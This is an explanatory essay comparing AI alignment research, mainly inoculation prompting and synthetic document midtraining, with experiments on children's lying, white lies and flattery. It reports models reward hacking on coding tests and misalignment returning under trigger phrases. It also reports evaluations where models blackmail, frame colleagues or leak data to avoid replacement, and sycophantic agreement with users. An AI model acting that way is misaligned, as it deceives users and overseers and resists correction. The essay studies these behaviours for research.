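Training on even harmless examples can make a model more misaligned. Daniel Tan, Anders Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found this in *Inoculation Prompting* when they trained a model to express odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. They attribute this to the examples suggesting bad intent, which moves the model away from the character of a helpful assistant in general.

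This doesn't always happen, though. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with openly available models at the UK AI Security Institute. Their models learned to cheat reliably, but only some of them became noticeably worse in other ways.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

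In October 2025 two groups, one of them Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, published a remedy called inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction to each training example that asks for the unwanted behaviour, trains the model as usual, and removes the instruction before anyone uses the model.

Tan and colleagues first tried this on harmless habits. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions with every answer in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples and removed it after training, the model answered new questions in English, often still in capitals.

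They then used the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training models on insecure code, on reward hacking and on the odd tastes. In all three cases, this made the models much less misaligned in unrelated conversations, though they kept the narrow habit the examples taught. An instruction that mentioned code but not its faults did not work.

This sentence doesn't give permission or call anything acceptable. Tan and colleagues think it works by making the examples less surprising. Suppose a model that can answer in Spanish or English would choose Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% with it. Each Spanish example pushes the model towards Spanish in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability it already gives to Spanish. The instruction therefore makes the push about 20 times weaker, reducing it from 0.99 to 0.05. An evil assistant can likewise be expected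 to write insecure code, so the model needs to change less to fit the examples.

Telling the model that cheating is acceptable might work for a related reason. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid's group proposes that models learn from pretraining text to associate cheating with bad character generally. If the instructions allow cheating on a task, a model that cheats is only following instructions, and training on its cheating no longer strengthens that association.

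### What the instruction suppresses

Wichers and colleagues trained a model with instructions that asked for the habit they wanted to prevent, and the habit became less common once they removed those instructions. In one experiment, every training example was a program that passed the visible test by cheating, and they added instructions such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case." With two of the four instructions they tried, the trained model solved more problems correctly than it had before training, apparently because it still learned from the examples how to write code and follow instructions.

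This seems to conflict with Tan's results, where the narrow habit survived. The results probably differ because the instructions described different behaviour. Tan's sentence, which was about evil in general, suppressed general misbehaviour, while Wichers's instructions suppressed the particular way of cheating they described.

Wichers and colleagues also found that instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually prevented more of it afterwards. The correlations were between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. In the fifth, the coding experiment above, none of the instructions made the untrained model cheat, but they still helped prevent cheating after training. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the instruction works by making cheating expected, unless it raised the probability of cheating by too little to notice.

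The method has practical limits too. A developer has to know which bad behaviour to ask for, and small changes of wording can matter a great deal. In training meant to stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers to maths problems, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". In two of the six models tested, the training also made the model more willing to misbehave when asked.

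Making a model agree less with users' mistakes doesn't necessarily make it correct them. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) used a similar maths task and found that the best placement of the instruction reduced agreement with users' false answers by 20.9 percentage points on average. But genuine corrections stayed below 0.6% in every version. The models instead refused the task, gave no usable answer, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's mistake.

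### Whether the words matter

If an instruction appears throughout training but not in ordinary use, the model may learn to misbehave only when it sees that instruction, whatever the instruction says. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) checked this by repeating seven earlier experiments with irrelevant sentences, including one about the rotation of Venus and one telling the model it was a perfume designer.

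Irrelevant sentences sometimes suppressed misbehaviour too. When the researchers rephrased the real instruction in many ways, so that the model couldn't rely on a fixed wording, much of the benefit disappeared in several experiments. Riché and Warncke conclude that part of the reported effect comes from the changed prompt, but they can't say how much. They mostly used weaker models and trained each version only once.

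There is also evidence that the instruction's meaning matters. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared relevant instructions with placebos in three models with 6.9 billion weights each. Instructions that asked for the bad behaviour reduced emergent misalignment more than the placebos did, and a strong instruction cut it from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

A developer can get a similar benefit without using words. *Inoculation Adapters Improve Upon Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains a small, removable set of weights to produce the bad behaviour, attaches it while the model learns a task, and then discards it. This supports Tan's explanation, because the removable weights already supply the bad behaviour, so training puts less pressure on the model to learn it. It also suggests that inoculation can work without the model understanding anything like permission.

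### Permission during reinforcement learning

Both original papers trained models to imitate fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, so permission to cheat changes what it tries as well as what it learns. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in this setting, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

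Jose and Stastny reproduced the benefit independently. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 103 coding problems with incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail, and told it about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. In some runs, they added the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" to the instructions. They trained five models with each set of instructions.

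They then tested the models in other situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from introducing a system that detects misalignment. In another, it ran part of a trading business and could expand its role by framing a colleague for breaking the law. Overall, models that had learned to cheat without permission behaved worse than models that had never learned to cheat, while those that had cheated with permission scored about the same.

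Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit. They trained Olmo-7B, a much smaller model, six times with different instructions, which ranged from asking it to cheat to telling it that cheating was misaligned. The model learned to cheat every time, and learned fastest when the instructions encouraged it. The models that behaved worst in the blackmail and framing tests had received inoculation instructions.

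This is fairly weak evidence against the method. With one run for each instruction, variation between runs could easily hide a benefit or produce an apparent harm. There was also little misbehaviour to prevent. In another of their experiments with the same model and a similar setup, the average rate across the misalignment tests was only 4.3%. Jose and Stastny's experiment deserves more weight because it had more runs and a clear problem to solve, but it used only one model and one set of tasks.

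### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

A model that behaves well after inoculation may still misbehave when its input resembles its training. Tan and colleagues noticed this in 2025, and Dubiński and colleagues investigated it further by training GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The model behaved well in ordinary tests, but its misalignment returned when they told it, "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." The same sentence had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

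Some cues even mean the opposite of the original instruction. In another experiment, the training examples included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's life, and the instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Without inoculation, the trained model called itself Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in the same unusual format. Inoculation reduced this almost to zero in most runs, but restoring the instruction raised it to nearly 100%. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also made the model call itself Hitler in a substantial share of answers. A differently worded instruction worked much better, and only very similar sentences brought the behavior back.

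Dubiński's closest match to the children's game is a set of trivia questions called Obvious Lies. The instruction is to give obviously incorrect answers to trivia and to be truthful and helpful about everything else. After training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such questions, the researchers asked it about unrelated topics.

After training on its own answers, GPT-4.1 showed no misalignment when instructed to answer trivia correctly. With the original instruction, about 12% of its answers to the unrelated questions were misaligned, even though that instruction had asked for lies only about trivia. The rate was about 22% when the training answers came from another model. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 6.3% when the training examples left out the reasoning before each answer and 3.1% when they included it.

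The danger for commercial models may be smaller than these results suggest. Anthropic trains on the model's own attempts and includes its reasoning, and both seem to help. Cheating on a test is also less sinister than imitating Hitler, and Dubiński and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning. Even so, a developer who only runs ordinary tests could miss the problem, because it is hard to guess which cues will bring the behaviour back.

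*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) blames attaching the same instruction to every training example, which doesn't show the model where the permission ends. Children may face a similar difficulty. A six-year-old who is allowed to lie about stickers on Monday has to work out whether the permission also covers card games, or lying to the same adult on Tuesday.

### Matching the children's experiment with the models'

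In both lines of work, someone permits behaviour that is usually wrong, and the learner gains by it. But the researchers measured different things.

| | Children in Singapore | Models in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted behaviour | Pointing to the wrong cup | Cheating on coding tests |
| Reward | A sticker | A higher score |
| While permission applied | Somewhat fewer lies than without it | Cheating continued, and Golechha's models learned it faster when encouraged |
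| In other situations | Not measured | Less misbehaviour in two studies, no clear benefit in one |

The third row contradicts the simple prediction that permission makes a learner break the rule less. This is likely because developers had already trained most of these models to follow instructions, while children also consider why an adult is saying something. The last row can't be compared. *The Permission Paradox* is therefore not evidence for or against inoculation prompting, although the two ideas are similar.

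The children also heard a mixed message, because the sentence that gave them permission began by calling wrong answers bad. Anthropic's researchers found that describing cheating as more misaligned during reinforcement learning made misbehaviour spread further. Arun Jose (2026), in *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, couldn't reproduce this when he trained models on fixed examples. If the effect is real, the permission in the Singapore wording should limit the spread, while calling wrong answers bad should increase it.

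A matching experiment would have children play a game for several days and then test their honesty. One group would play the hiding game after an adult told them, without using the word "bad", that tricking the other player is part of the game. A second group would play the hiding game without being given this permission, and a third would play a game that involved no deception. A different adult would then run the peeking game in another room and count how many of the children who peeked denied it.

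If permission works for children as it seems to for models, the first group should lie about peeking no more than the third, and the second group should lie more than both. The test depends on the second group lying more, because if winning stickers by deception doesn't make children less honest elsewhere, there is no effect for permission to prevent. This was part of the difficulty with Golechha's experiment too. The researchers could also repeat the peeking game with the two cups on the table, to see whether a reminder of the first game brings the lying back.

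Such a study would have to be fairly large. If 60% of the peekers lied in one group and 40% in another, it would need about 95 peekers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About two-thirds of the children in Talwar's 2015 experiment peeked, so the study would need roughly 140 children per group, or 420 across three groups. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

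The reverse test is to give models the children's instructions without further training, which would be much cheaper. KnownLieBench's customer-service agents lied much more often when the researchers told them to than when they had only a business incentive. An intermediate version would tell the agents that the rules allow either a right or a wrong answer. If they then lied less than they did with the incentive alone, they would show the same paradox as the children.

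## Honesty taught by stories, promises and adult example

Parents and teachers try to teach honesty by reading children stories about it, asking them to promise to tell the truth, or hoping they will copy a truthful adult. They rarely give children permission to lie. AI developers have tried something similar to the stories by training models on documents that describe how an AI behaves.

### Washington, Pinocchio and the wolf

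Lee, Talwar and colleagues (2014), in *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?*, tested three famous stories on 268 Canadian children aged three to seven. Each child played the guessing version of the peeking game. The experimenter left the child alone, supposedly to fetch a storybook from her car. She read it to the child when she came back, so the story could affect the child's answer but not the peeking.

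Each child heard one of four stories. In one, Pinocchio's nose grows whenever he lies. In another, a shepherd boy raises so many false alarms that nobody believes him when a wolf comes and eats him and his sheep. In the third, George Washington admits cutting down his father's cherry tree, and his father praises him for telling the truth. A control group heard "The Tortoise and the Hare", which has nothing to do with honesty. The experimenter then asked every child to tell the truth. She also asked those who had heard about Washington to be like him, and those who had heard about Pinocchio or the shepherd boy not to be like that character.

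The researchers had expected all three stories to work, but only Washington's significantly reduced lying. They then read another 60 children a version with a new ending, in which George lies about the tree and his father finds out, takes away his axe and says he is very disappointed. This version did not significantly reduce lying, and Lee and colleagues conclude that praising honesty may work better than warning against dishonesty.

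The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The researchers compared each version with the tortoise story but did not report a direct comparison of the two endings. The new ending also changed both what George did and what happened to him, so the children no longer heard about anyone owning up. The paper describes the rest of the procedure as identical, which, taken literally, means the experimenter asked children to be like a boy who had just lied.

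### What the 2025 studies replicated

Two Chinese studies repeated the comparison in 2025. *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* replaced the Western stories with local ones. In one, Guo Moruo admits picking his uncle's flowers and his uncle praises him. In another, Sima Guang lies about having found an easier way to peel walnuts, and his father punishes him. In *The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour*, Liang, Wang and Zhou (2025) kept the Washington and wolf stories but tested older children. They later gave another 50 children the version of the Washington story with the unhappy ending.

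| Study | Children | Honest after a neutral story | Honest after a story that rewards confession | Honest after a story that punishes lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 3 to 7, Canada | about 30% | about 50% | No significant change |
| *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* | 5 to 6, eastern China | 8% | 36% | 14% |
| Liang and colleagues | 7 to 11, Ningbo | 43% | 79% | 60% (unhappy Washington ending) |

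The first two rows include only children who had peeked. Liang and colleagues also counted children who truthfully said they had not peeked, which makes their honesty percentages higher. If fewer children in the Washington group happened to peek, this would also make the story look more effective than it was, because the children heard it after their chance to peek. Liang and colleagues also seem to have reused the first control group for the later experiment.

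Both studies, one with new characters and the other with older children, replicated the finding that children are more honest after a story in which confession is rewarded. Neither found a significant benefit from stories in which lying is punished. But honesty was slightly higher after those stories than after the neutral ones, and with only 36 to 54 children in a group, the studies could easily have missed a modest benefit. The safer conclusion is that stories about punished lying work less well than stories about rewarded confession, which the study of younger children tested directly and confirmed.

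That paper also reviews less encouraging results. Neither kind of story helped children aged three to six in Romania. In Singapore, a story that rewarded honesty worked at ages three and four but not at five and six. In another experiment, such stories worked only when an adult encouraged children to be like the hero, though the Chinese kindergarten children received no such encouragement and still confessed more often. Also telling children that the experimenter would be happy to hear the truth made no difference, and 37% confessed after the story and this appeal together.

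All of these experiments measured honesty within minutes of telling the story, so they can't show that children who grow up hearing about George Washington and the cherry tree become more honest.

The authority behind a moral message may also matter. Aarhus University's *When it comes to honesty, children listen more to family* describes an experiment in which more than 750 Tanzanian students aged 8 to 16 tossed a coin in private and got a prize if they reported a win. They cheated less after a short reminder that cheating went against family values or the law. A religious reminder had little effect, although Tanzania is a very religious country.

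### Knowing the right answer and giving it

In their 2002 experiments with the Barney doll, Talwar and colleagues also asked children to imagine that they had broken a glass their mother had told them not to play with, and to say what they would tell her if she asked about it. All 21 of the seven-year-olds said they would own up, but 16 of the 19 who had peeked at the doll denied having done so.

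Across all ages, children's answers to the moral questions did not predict whether they lied about peeking. In a second experiment, liars were more likely than confessors to have recognised a story character's denial as a lie. Perhaps the children who understood lying best were also the best at it. Confessing to breaking an imaginary glass also has no consequences, whereas a child who admitted peeking could expect to lose a prize.

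The researchers studied this because North American courts required child witnesses to show that they understood lying and then promise to tell the truth. A third experiment separated these two requirements. Among children who had peeked, 75% lied after discussing lying with the experimenter, and 59% lied after only promising to tell the truth. A promise was therefore more effective than a moral discussion, though most who promised after peeking still lied.

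Older children sometimes take back a lie after promising to tell the truth. Jarrett (2010), in *Asking children and teenagers to promise to tell the truth actually works*, describes an experiment by Angela Evans and Kang Lee with just over a hundred 8- to 16-year-olds. They could win $10 for a perfect score on a quiz that included two impossible questions. About half looked up the answers, and 84% of these denied it. After they discussed morality and promised to tell the truth, the share fell to 65%. In a smaller experiment with the discussion but no promise, it fell only from 82% to 79%. Some of these children changed their story after they had answered, though Talwar and her colleagues had suspected that appeals to honesty work only before then.

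Leigh (2020), in *Promises found to reduce cheating in large study of adolescents*, reports that 640 Indian 10- to 14-year-olds cheated less after promising to be truthful, even though nobody could tell which of them had kept their word. Fear of being caught breaking a promise therefore doesn't fully explain the effect, and some of the children must have disliked breaking a promise for its own sake.

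Younger children may not yet feel bound by a promise. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that a promise reduced lying among seven- and eight-year-olds, while three- and four-year-olds lied less after looking in a mirror, pointing to parts of their face and saying their name and age. A promise made almost no difference to the three-year-olds in Talwar's third experiment. These studies are hard to compare closely, however. *Cheating and the effect of promises in Indian and German children* (2023) points out that some researchers asked children to tell the truth about something they had already done, while others asked them not to cheat.

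### When the adult lies first

In *Follow the liar* (2014), Chelsea Hays and Leslie Carver tested how an adult's lie affects children's honesty. UC San Diego's *Lied-to Children More Likely to Cheat and Lie* describes the experiment. An experimenter told about half of 186 children, aged three to seven, that there was "a huge bowl of candy in the next room", but soon admitted that this was a trick to get them to come and play. The experimenter simply invited the other children to play. All the children then played the guessing game, with 90 seconds alone and Beethoven's "Für Elise" as the misleading sound.

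Among the five- to seven-year-olds who had not heard the lie, about 60% peeked, and about 60% of the peekers lied. Among those who had heard it, nearly 80% peeked, and nearly 90% of the peekers lied. The share who both peeked and lied therefore roughly doubled, from 36% to about 70%. The three- and four-year-olds behaved much the same whether or not they had heard the lie. Hays and Carver suggest that the younger children's theory of mind was not yet good enough for the adult's dishonesty to matter to them, but the experiment didn't test this.

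The older children may have been copying the adult, or they may have decided that honesty didn't matter to this person or that they didn't owe a liar honesty. Copying a lie doesn't easily explain the increase in peeking, since peeking breaks a rule but isn't a lie. The increase makes more sense if the children had stopped taking the adult's rules seriously. They had also just lost a bowl of sweets, and disappointment alone could make a child less cooperative. A study could test this by having the adult make an honest mistake about the sweets. Having a different adult ask about the peeking would show whether the children had become less honest in general or only with the person who had deceived them.

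Parents' lies could matter more than a stranger's, and they are very common. *Parenting by Lying* (Setoh, Low and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which about 78% of American parents and 98% of Chinese parents admitted lying to influence their children, for example by threatening to call the police. Children who hear more of these lies also lie more, including in a Canadian laboratory study of 6- to 12-year-olds. But these are correlations. A parent with poor self-control, for example, might both lie to a child and pass on other habits that encourage lying. The experiments avoid this problem, but they used strangers and measured only immediate reactions.

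### A year with a mentor

The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from a programme that didn't teach honesty as a subject. Abeler, Falk and Kosse (2021), in *Malleability of Preferences for Honesty*, studied 590 children in Cologne and Bonn whose parents had low incomes, had no qualification for university, or lived apart. They offered 212 of them, chosen at random, a mentor, usually a university student, to spend an afternoon a week with them for up to a year. The children were nearly eight when the programme began. They cooked, played football or went to the zoo with their mentors, who were meant to use praise and avoid punishment.

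About four years after the programme ended, the researchers tested the honesty of 394 of the children, who were twelve and a half on average. Each child silently predicted the roll of a die, rolled it in private and reported whether the prediction was right. A "yes" earned €2.50, more than half the average weekly pocket money. Nobody else could know what a child had predicted, so the researchers couldn't tell whether any individual child had lied. But if every child were honest, only about one in six (16.7%) should say "yes".

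In the control group 64.7% said "yes", compared with 53.5% of the children who had been offered a mentor. If no child denied a correct prediction, the share of wrong predictors who lied is

(64.7 − 16.7) / (100 − 16.7) = 57.6%

in the control group, and 44.2% in the mentoring group. About a quarter of the second group never actually received mentoring, so the effect on those who did is probably larger. About a third of the original children did not take the test, but the proportion was the same in both groups.

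This is much more impressive than a difference measured minutes after a story, but with the fullest set of statistical controls, the gap between the groups shrinks from 11.2 to 9.6 percentage points and is only borderline significant. The experiment also can't show which part of mentoring mattered. The effect was strongest for children whose mothers were less warm towards them, and Abeler and colleagues think the mentors supplied some of the warmth missing at home. That may be right, but the mentors were also more trusting than the mothers and gave the children a new adult to copy.

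### From children's stories to training documents

This evidence predicts that stories and examples can change how honestly a learner behaves, but that what the learner says about honesty is a poor guide to what it does when tempted. The seven-year-olds are the clearest example, because an adult who had only asked them about the broken glass would have wrongly expected all of them to confess.

Developers can give a model the equivalent of a story through synthetic document finetuning. They choose a message, have another model write thousands of articles, lectures or stories that convey it, and train on these as if they were ordinary text. They call this midtraining when it happens between pretraining and the later stages, which often include reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can then reward the model for behavior quite different from what the documents conveyed.

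### A model that approved of cheating

Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs*, whose coding problems with faulty tests were discussed earlier under inoculation prompting, is mainly about this kind of training. They asked whether documents could inoculate a model in advance, so that learning to cheat on code would not make it behave worse in other ways.

Researchers produced about 56,000 documents, roughly 200 million words and word fragments, which presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and repair flaws. One article retells the story of OpenAI's boat-racing agent and describes searching for loopholes like the one the agent found as a foundation of trustworthy AI. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on an equal mixture of these documents and ordinary text.

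The model appeared to have learned the message. Its responses were more favourable to reward hacking than the original model's, both when it was asked directly and in tasks where the subject came up only indirectly. They remained so when the researchers argued against this view over several turns. Its responses to examples of its own cheating were also more approving.

The researchers then rewarded the model for passing the faulty tests, and it learned to cheat almost every time. They rated each trained model on ten measures of misconduct in other situations and averaged the ratings, with higher scores meaning worse behaviour. The documents had made the problem worse. Five models that had learned to cheat without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36, while four that had been given the documents first scored between 0.37 and 0.55.

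On one of the ten measures, the documents had made the model worse before any reward training. The difference between the groups was still statistically significant when the researchers left that measure out.

Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the association they were supposed to weaken. That is plausible, because an article defending reward hacking has to mention the criticism of it. The article about the boat, for example, opens with a recollection that the agent's behaviour had felt like a warning. From thousands of such articles, a model could learn to praise reward hacking when asked, but also to associate it more closely with AI systems that go wrong.

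A second set of about 19,000 documents served as a positive control, a check that the method can work at all. These documents described reward-hacking models as favoring consequentialist answers to ethical questions, which means judging an action by its results. Learning to cheat did not normally affect how Llama answered such questions. After training on the documents and then learning to cheat, it gave significantly more consequentialist answers than after either step alone. The documents could therefore influence what the model learned later, at least when they introduced a new association.

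The researchers conclude that documents can add new associations more easily than override old ones. But the two sets also differed in subject and length, and the experiment used only one model and one set of coding problems. A much larger set of documents might have overridden the old associations.

The comparison with the seven-year-olds is also imprecise. They said they would be honest and then lied, whereas Llama said reward hacking was fine and then did it, which is consistent. The expectation that a model with this opinion would behave well elsewhere was wrong. In both cases, a researcher who relied on interviews would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

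### Whether the lesson survives later training

An experiment from March 2026 matches the moral stories more closely. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training one model on 230,000 documents in which AIs faced a choice and behaved well, and another on the same number in which they behaved badly. A third model was trained on neither set. All three were about the size of the company's o4-mini, and all three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems, with no safety training.

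On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the models ranked as expected, with the one trained on text about good AIs doing best. The ranking mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. In conversations, the model trained on text about good AIs and the one trained on text about bad AIs usually behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the one trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, for example on coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, they did not differ significantly on average.

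Tice and colleagues, who created these documents, had earlier found that training a model on text about badly behaved AIs made it behave worse. OpenAI's result suggests that the influence of both bad and good examples can fade during later training. Its researchers think that either kind of document may just make the subject more prominent for the model, whatever the moral. They also acknowledge that the documents may have been too few or of the wrong kind.

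Documents seem to affect a model more when it is also trained on examples of the behaviour they describe. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that explained a set of principles and the reasons for them, then on example conversations that followed those principles. In the tests, the model managed a company's email, discovered that the company might replace it, and could try to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data.

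| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either kind of training | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents followed by example conversations | 5% | 7% |

Explaining the rules helped as well. Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its rules to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases when the documents only stated them, but in 2% when the documents also explained the reasons. However, with enough example conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 became almost harmless in these tests even without the documents. Li and colleagues therefore warn that the documents might add little for a model that goes through extensive reasoning training, as the model in OpenAI's experiment did.

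A developer can also skip the documents and reward good behaviour directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, using realistic scenarios that called for beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of tests, including some outside the subjects they had trained on, and the improvement lasted despite attempts to undermine it. The child evidence would lead us to expect this if a year with a mentor is more like practice than like a story. But mentoring differs from reinforcement learning in so many ways that the resemblance is only suggestive.

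### Models whose developers lie to them

None of these experiments tested what happens when a model finds out that its developers have lied to it, and it is unclear whether any others have. Developers do give models false information. The email test uses an invented company and an invented threat to replace the model, and synthetic documents can make a model act as if it believes something false. But the researchers were studying whether the model behaved well or believed the documents, and they didn't then reveal the deception and measure the model's honesty.

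Hays and Carver's experiment would be easy to adapt for AI models. A researcher could tell a model that its comments on a task would go to the engineers who maintain it, then admit that this was untrue and give it a coding problem that it could pass only by cheating. A comparison group would get the same problem without the lie, and a third would hear about an honest mistake. The researcher would count how many models cheated and how many of those denied it when asked. In half of the conversations, a different user could ask the question, to see whether any dishonesty was aimed only at the person who had lied.

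Even a clear result would apply only within a conversation, because a model with fixed weights does not remember the lie afterwards unless something stores it. Testing for a long-term effect would require training a model on accounts of developers deceiving models, then testing its honesty with developers who had told it nothing false.

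## White lies, flattery and sycophancy

Parents who want honest children usually also expect them to thank an aunt warmly for a present they dislike. Children therefore learn that adults scold them for some false statements and approve of others. Sycophancy in AI models may have a similar origin, because the people who score a model's answers may enjoy being told that they are right. Experiments on polite lies can vary the listener's feelings, presence and needs separately to help show what the liar is responding to.

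### Unwanted soap and a marked nose

In 2007 Talwar, Murphy and Lee gave children aged 3 to 11 a disappointing present, a bar of soap. According to Leiden Psychology Blog, more of the children lied about it than told the truth, and even more lied when their parents told them to. *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reviews similar experiments in which children as young as three or four said they liked a gift, then told their parents they didn't. According to *Prosocial lie-telling in preschoolers*, older children are better at supporting the lie, for example by smiling a lot or explaining why the gift is just what they wanted.

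The motive is less clear. A child might want to spare the giver's feelings or just get through an awkward moment. The coached children may only have been obeying their parents, who were asking for something they would punish in other situations.

In *Emergence of White-Lie Telling in Children Between 3 and 7 Years* (Talwar and Lee, 2002), an experimenter with a visible mark on her nose asked each child, "Do I look okay for the photo?" before the child took her photograph. Most children said yes. Undergraduates who watched the videos couldn't distinguish these children from others who had truthfully said yes to an experimenter with a clean nose.

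Unlike the young liars in the peeking game, these children faced no follow-up question, so a single "yes" was enough. Some may have said yes out of habit, like the Polish toddlers, rather than to be polite. A later version of the experiment suggests that habit isn't the whole explanation. In *Face Culture and Prosocial Value Conflict* (Sun, Du and Cui, 2026), most children told the experimenter the truth about a mark on her nose once they realised that the truth would help her.

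### Praise for an artist who is listening

To compare what children say to someone with what they think, Genyue Fu and Kang Lee asked three- to six-year-olds to rate drawings by strangers and by people they knew, sometimes in front of the artist and sometimes not. University of Toronto Magazine reports that three-year-olds gave the same ratings either way. About half of the four-year-olds flattered the artist, and five- and six-year-olds gave higher ratings when the artist was there. Liking the drawings can't explain this difference, because a child who liked a drawing would also praise it in the artist's absence.

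Flattery may have more to do with being liked than with comforting anyone, since children flatter even when the artist isn't unhappy. *Diminished Social Motivation Negatively Impacts Reputation Management* describes flattery as one of the most powerful ways of winning someone's favour. If children flatter to win favour, they should do so most with people whose good opinion they still need to win.

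The evidence on whether children lie more to people they know is mixed. Sun and colleagues cite a study in which children told more white lies to familiar adults than to unfamiliar ones, but *Antisocial and Prosocial Lies*, a thesis from McGill University, found that children lied more to an unfamiliar adult than to a parent. Both results could be right if children feel sure of a parent's affection but not of a teacher's. Testing this would require an experiment with a parent, a teacher and a stranger.

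Adults seem to reward children for this kind of tact. In a study described by Baptist News Global, 267 adults watched videos of children aged 6 to 15 telling the truth or lying. In some situations, they judged children who told the blunt truth more harshly than those who lied or gave a vague answer. The adults were evaluating answers, much as raters do when they compare a chatbot's responses. The study didn't test whether such judgements change how children behave, but a child who noticed them would have a good reason to be less blunt.

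### Praise for an artist who is sad

In *Children tell white lies to make others feel better* (2015), Felix Warneken and Emily Orlins tried to separate politeness from an attempt to comfort someone. An adult showed children a bad drawing she had made and was either sad about her lack of skill or untroubled by it. The children had already sorted other drawings into good and bad piles, and now had to say which pile hers belonged in. Big Think's *Around Age Seven, Kids Lie More to Spare Others’ Feelings* reports the proportions who put it on the good pile.

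| Age | Lied to the sad artist | Lied to the untroubled artist |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% | 29% |
| 7 to 8 | 71% | 29% |
| 10 to 11 | 75% | 8% |

If the children were only being polite, they should have lied to both artists about equally often. From the age of seven, they were significantly more likely to lie to the sad one. The five-year-olds showed only a trend in that direction, but the study had about 80 children, or roughly 13 for each percentage in the table, so a difference of four children could produce that trend. After an adult demonstrated the white lie in a second phase, all three age groups told it more often to the sad artist. The youngest may have cared about her feelings from the start without realising that they could lie to help.

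Some of the children who told the truth were also kind. They told the artist to keep practising, and one said of her drawing, "It's not bad, it's modern!"

Sun and colleagues ran a larger version with 393 Chinese children aged 4 to 11, who put a bad painting into a red bag for good paintings or a blue bag for bad ones. When the artist was present and sad, 75.3% of the children called the painting good, compared with 17.2% when the artist was absent and indifferent. Sadness had a larger effect than presence, since the odds of a white lie were about eight times as high when the artist was absent but sad as when the artist was absent and indifferent, and less than three times as high when the artist was present but indifferent.

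An absent artist can't be grateful for praise, so these lies look kinder than flattery. But an experimenter was still listening, and the children may have wanted her to think well of them. She also asked for the children's "true opinion" in the sad conditions, but apparently not in the indifferent ones. That difference should have made the children with a sad artist more honest, so it can't explain why they lied more.

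### When the truth would help more

Comforting someone can conflict with helping them. In Sun's second study, with 236 children aged 6 to 11, the artist was about to enter the painting in a competition. In the conditions where the artist hoped to do well, the experimenter explained that criticism might hurt but would let the artist improve the painting, while praise would please the artist but might lead to no changes. White lies were now much rarer, at 11.9% to 34.5% across the four conditions.

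The effect of age also reversed. In the first study, 86.4% of the 9- to 11-year-olds lied to the sad artist who was present, compared with 57.9% of the youngest children. In the second, only 13.8% of the 10- and 11-year-olds told white lies, compared with 31.2% of the 6- and 7-year-olds. The older children seem to have been more likely to lie when they could offer only comfort, and to tell the truth when it was useful.

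Sun and colleagues conclude that children weigh the costs and benefits for the other person. That is possible, but the experimenter spelled out the consequences, which left the children little to weigh themselves. The group with the highest rate of lying had an indifferent artist in the room, and it also seems to have been the only group the experimenter didn't ask for a true opinion. That request could account for some of the differences within the second study.

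If empathy causes these lies, increasing a child's empathy should produce more of them. Thiede, Stengelin and colleagues tested this with 96 German children aged five to eight in *Testing Causal Effects of Empathy on Children's Prosociality in Politeness Dilemmas* (2023). An experimenter read stories to all the children. She talked to half of them about what the characters felt and how that made her feel, and to the others about objects in the pictures. The first group's empathy scores rose by about 1.5 points on a 20-point scale, while the other group's hardly changed.

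All the children then met a sad artist. Of those with the empathy training, 21% lied to her, compared with 33% of the others, a difference of six children that could easily be chance. The training was brief and its effect small, so this result doesn't rule out a role for empathy. But the children who had scored higher on empathy before the training were no more likely to lie than the rest. They were more likely to encourage the artist, which they could do without calling the drawing good. Thiede and colleagues suggest that children who lie to a sad person may be following a rule of politeness or feeling guilty.

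### Lying for someone else's prize

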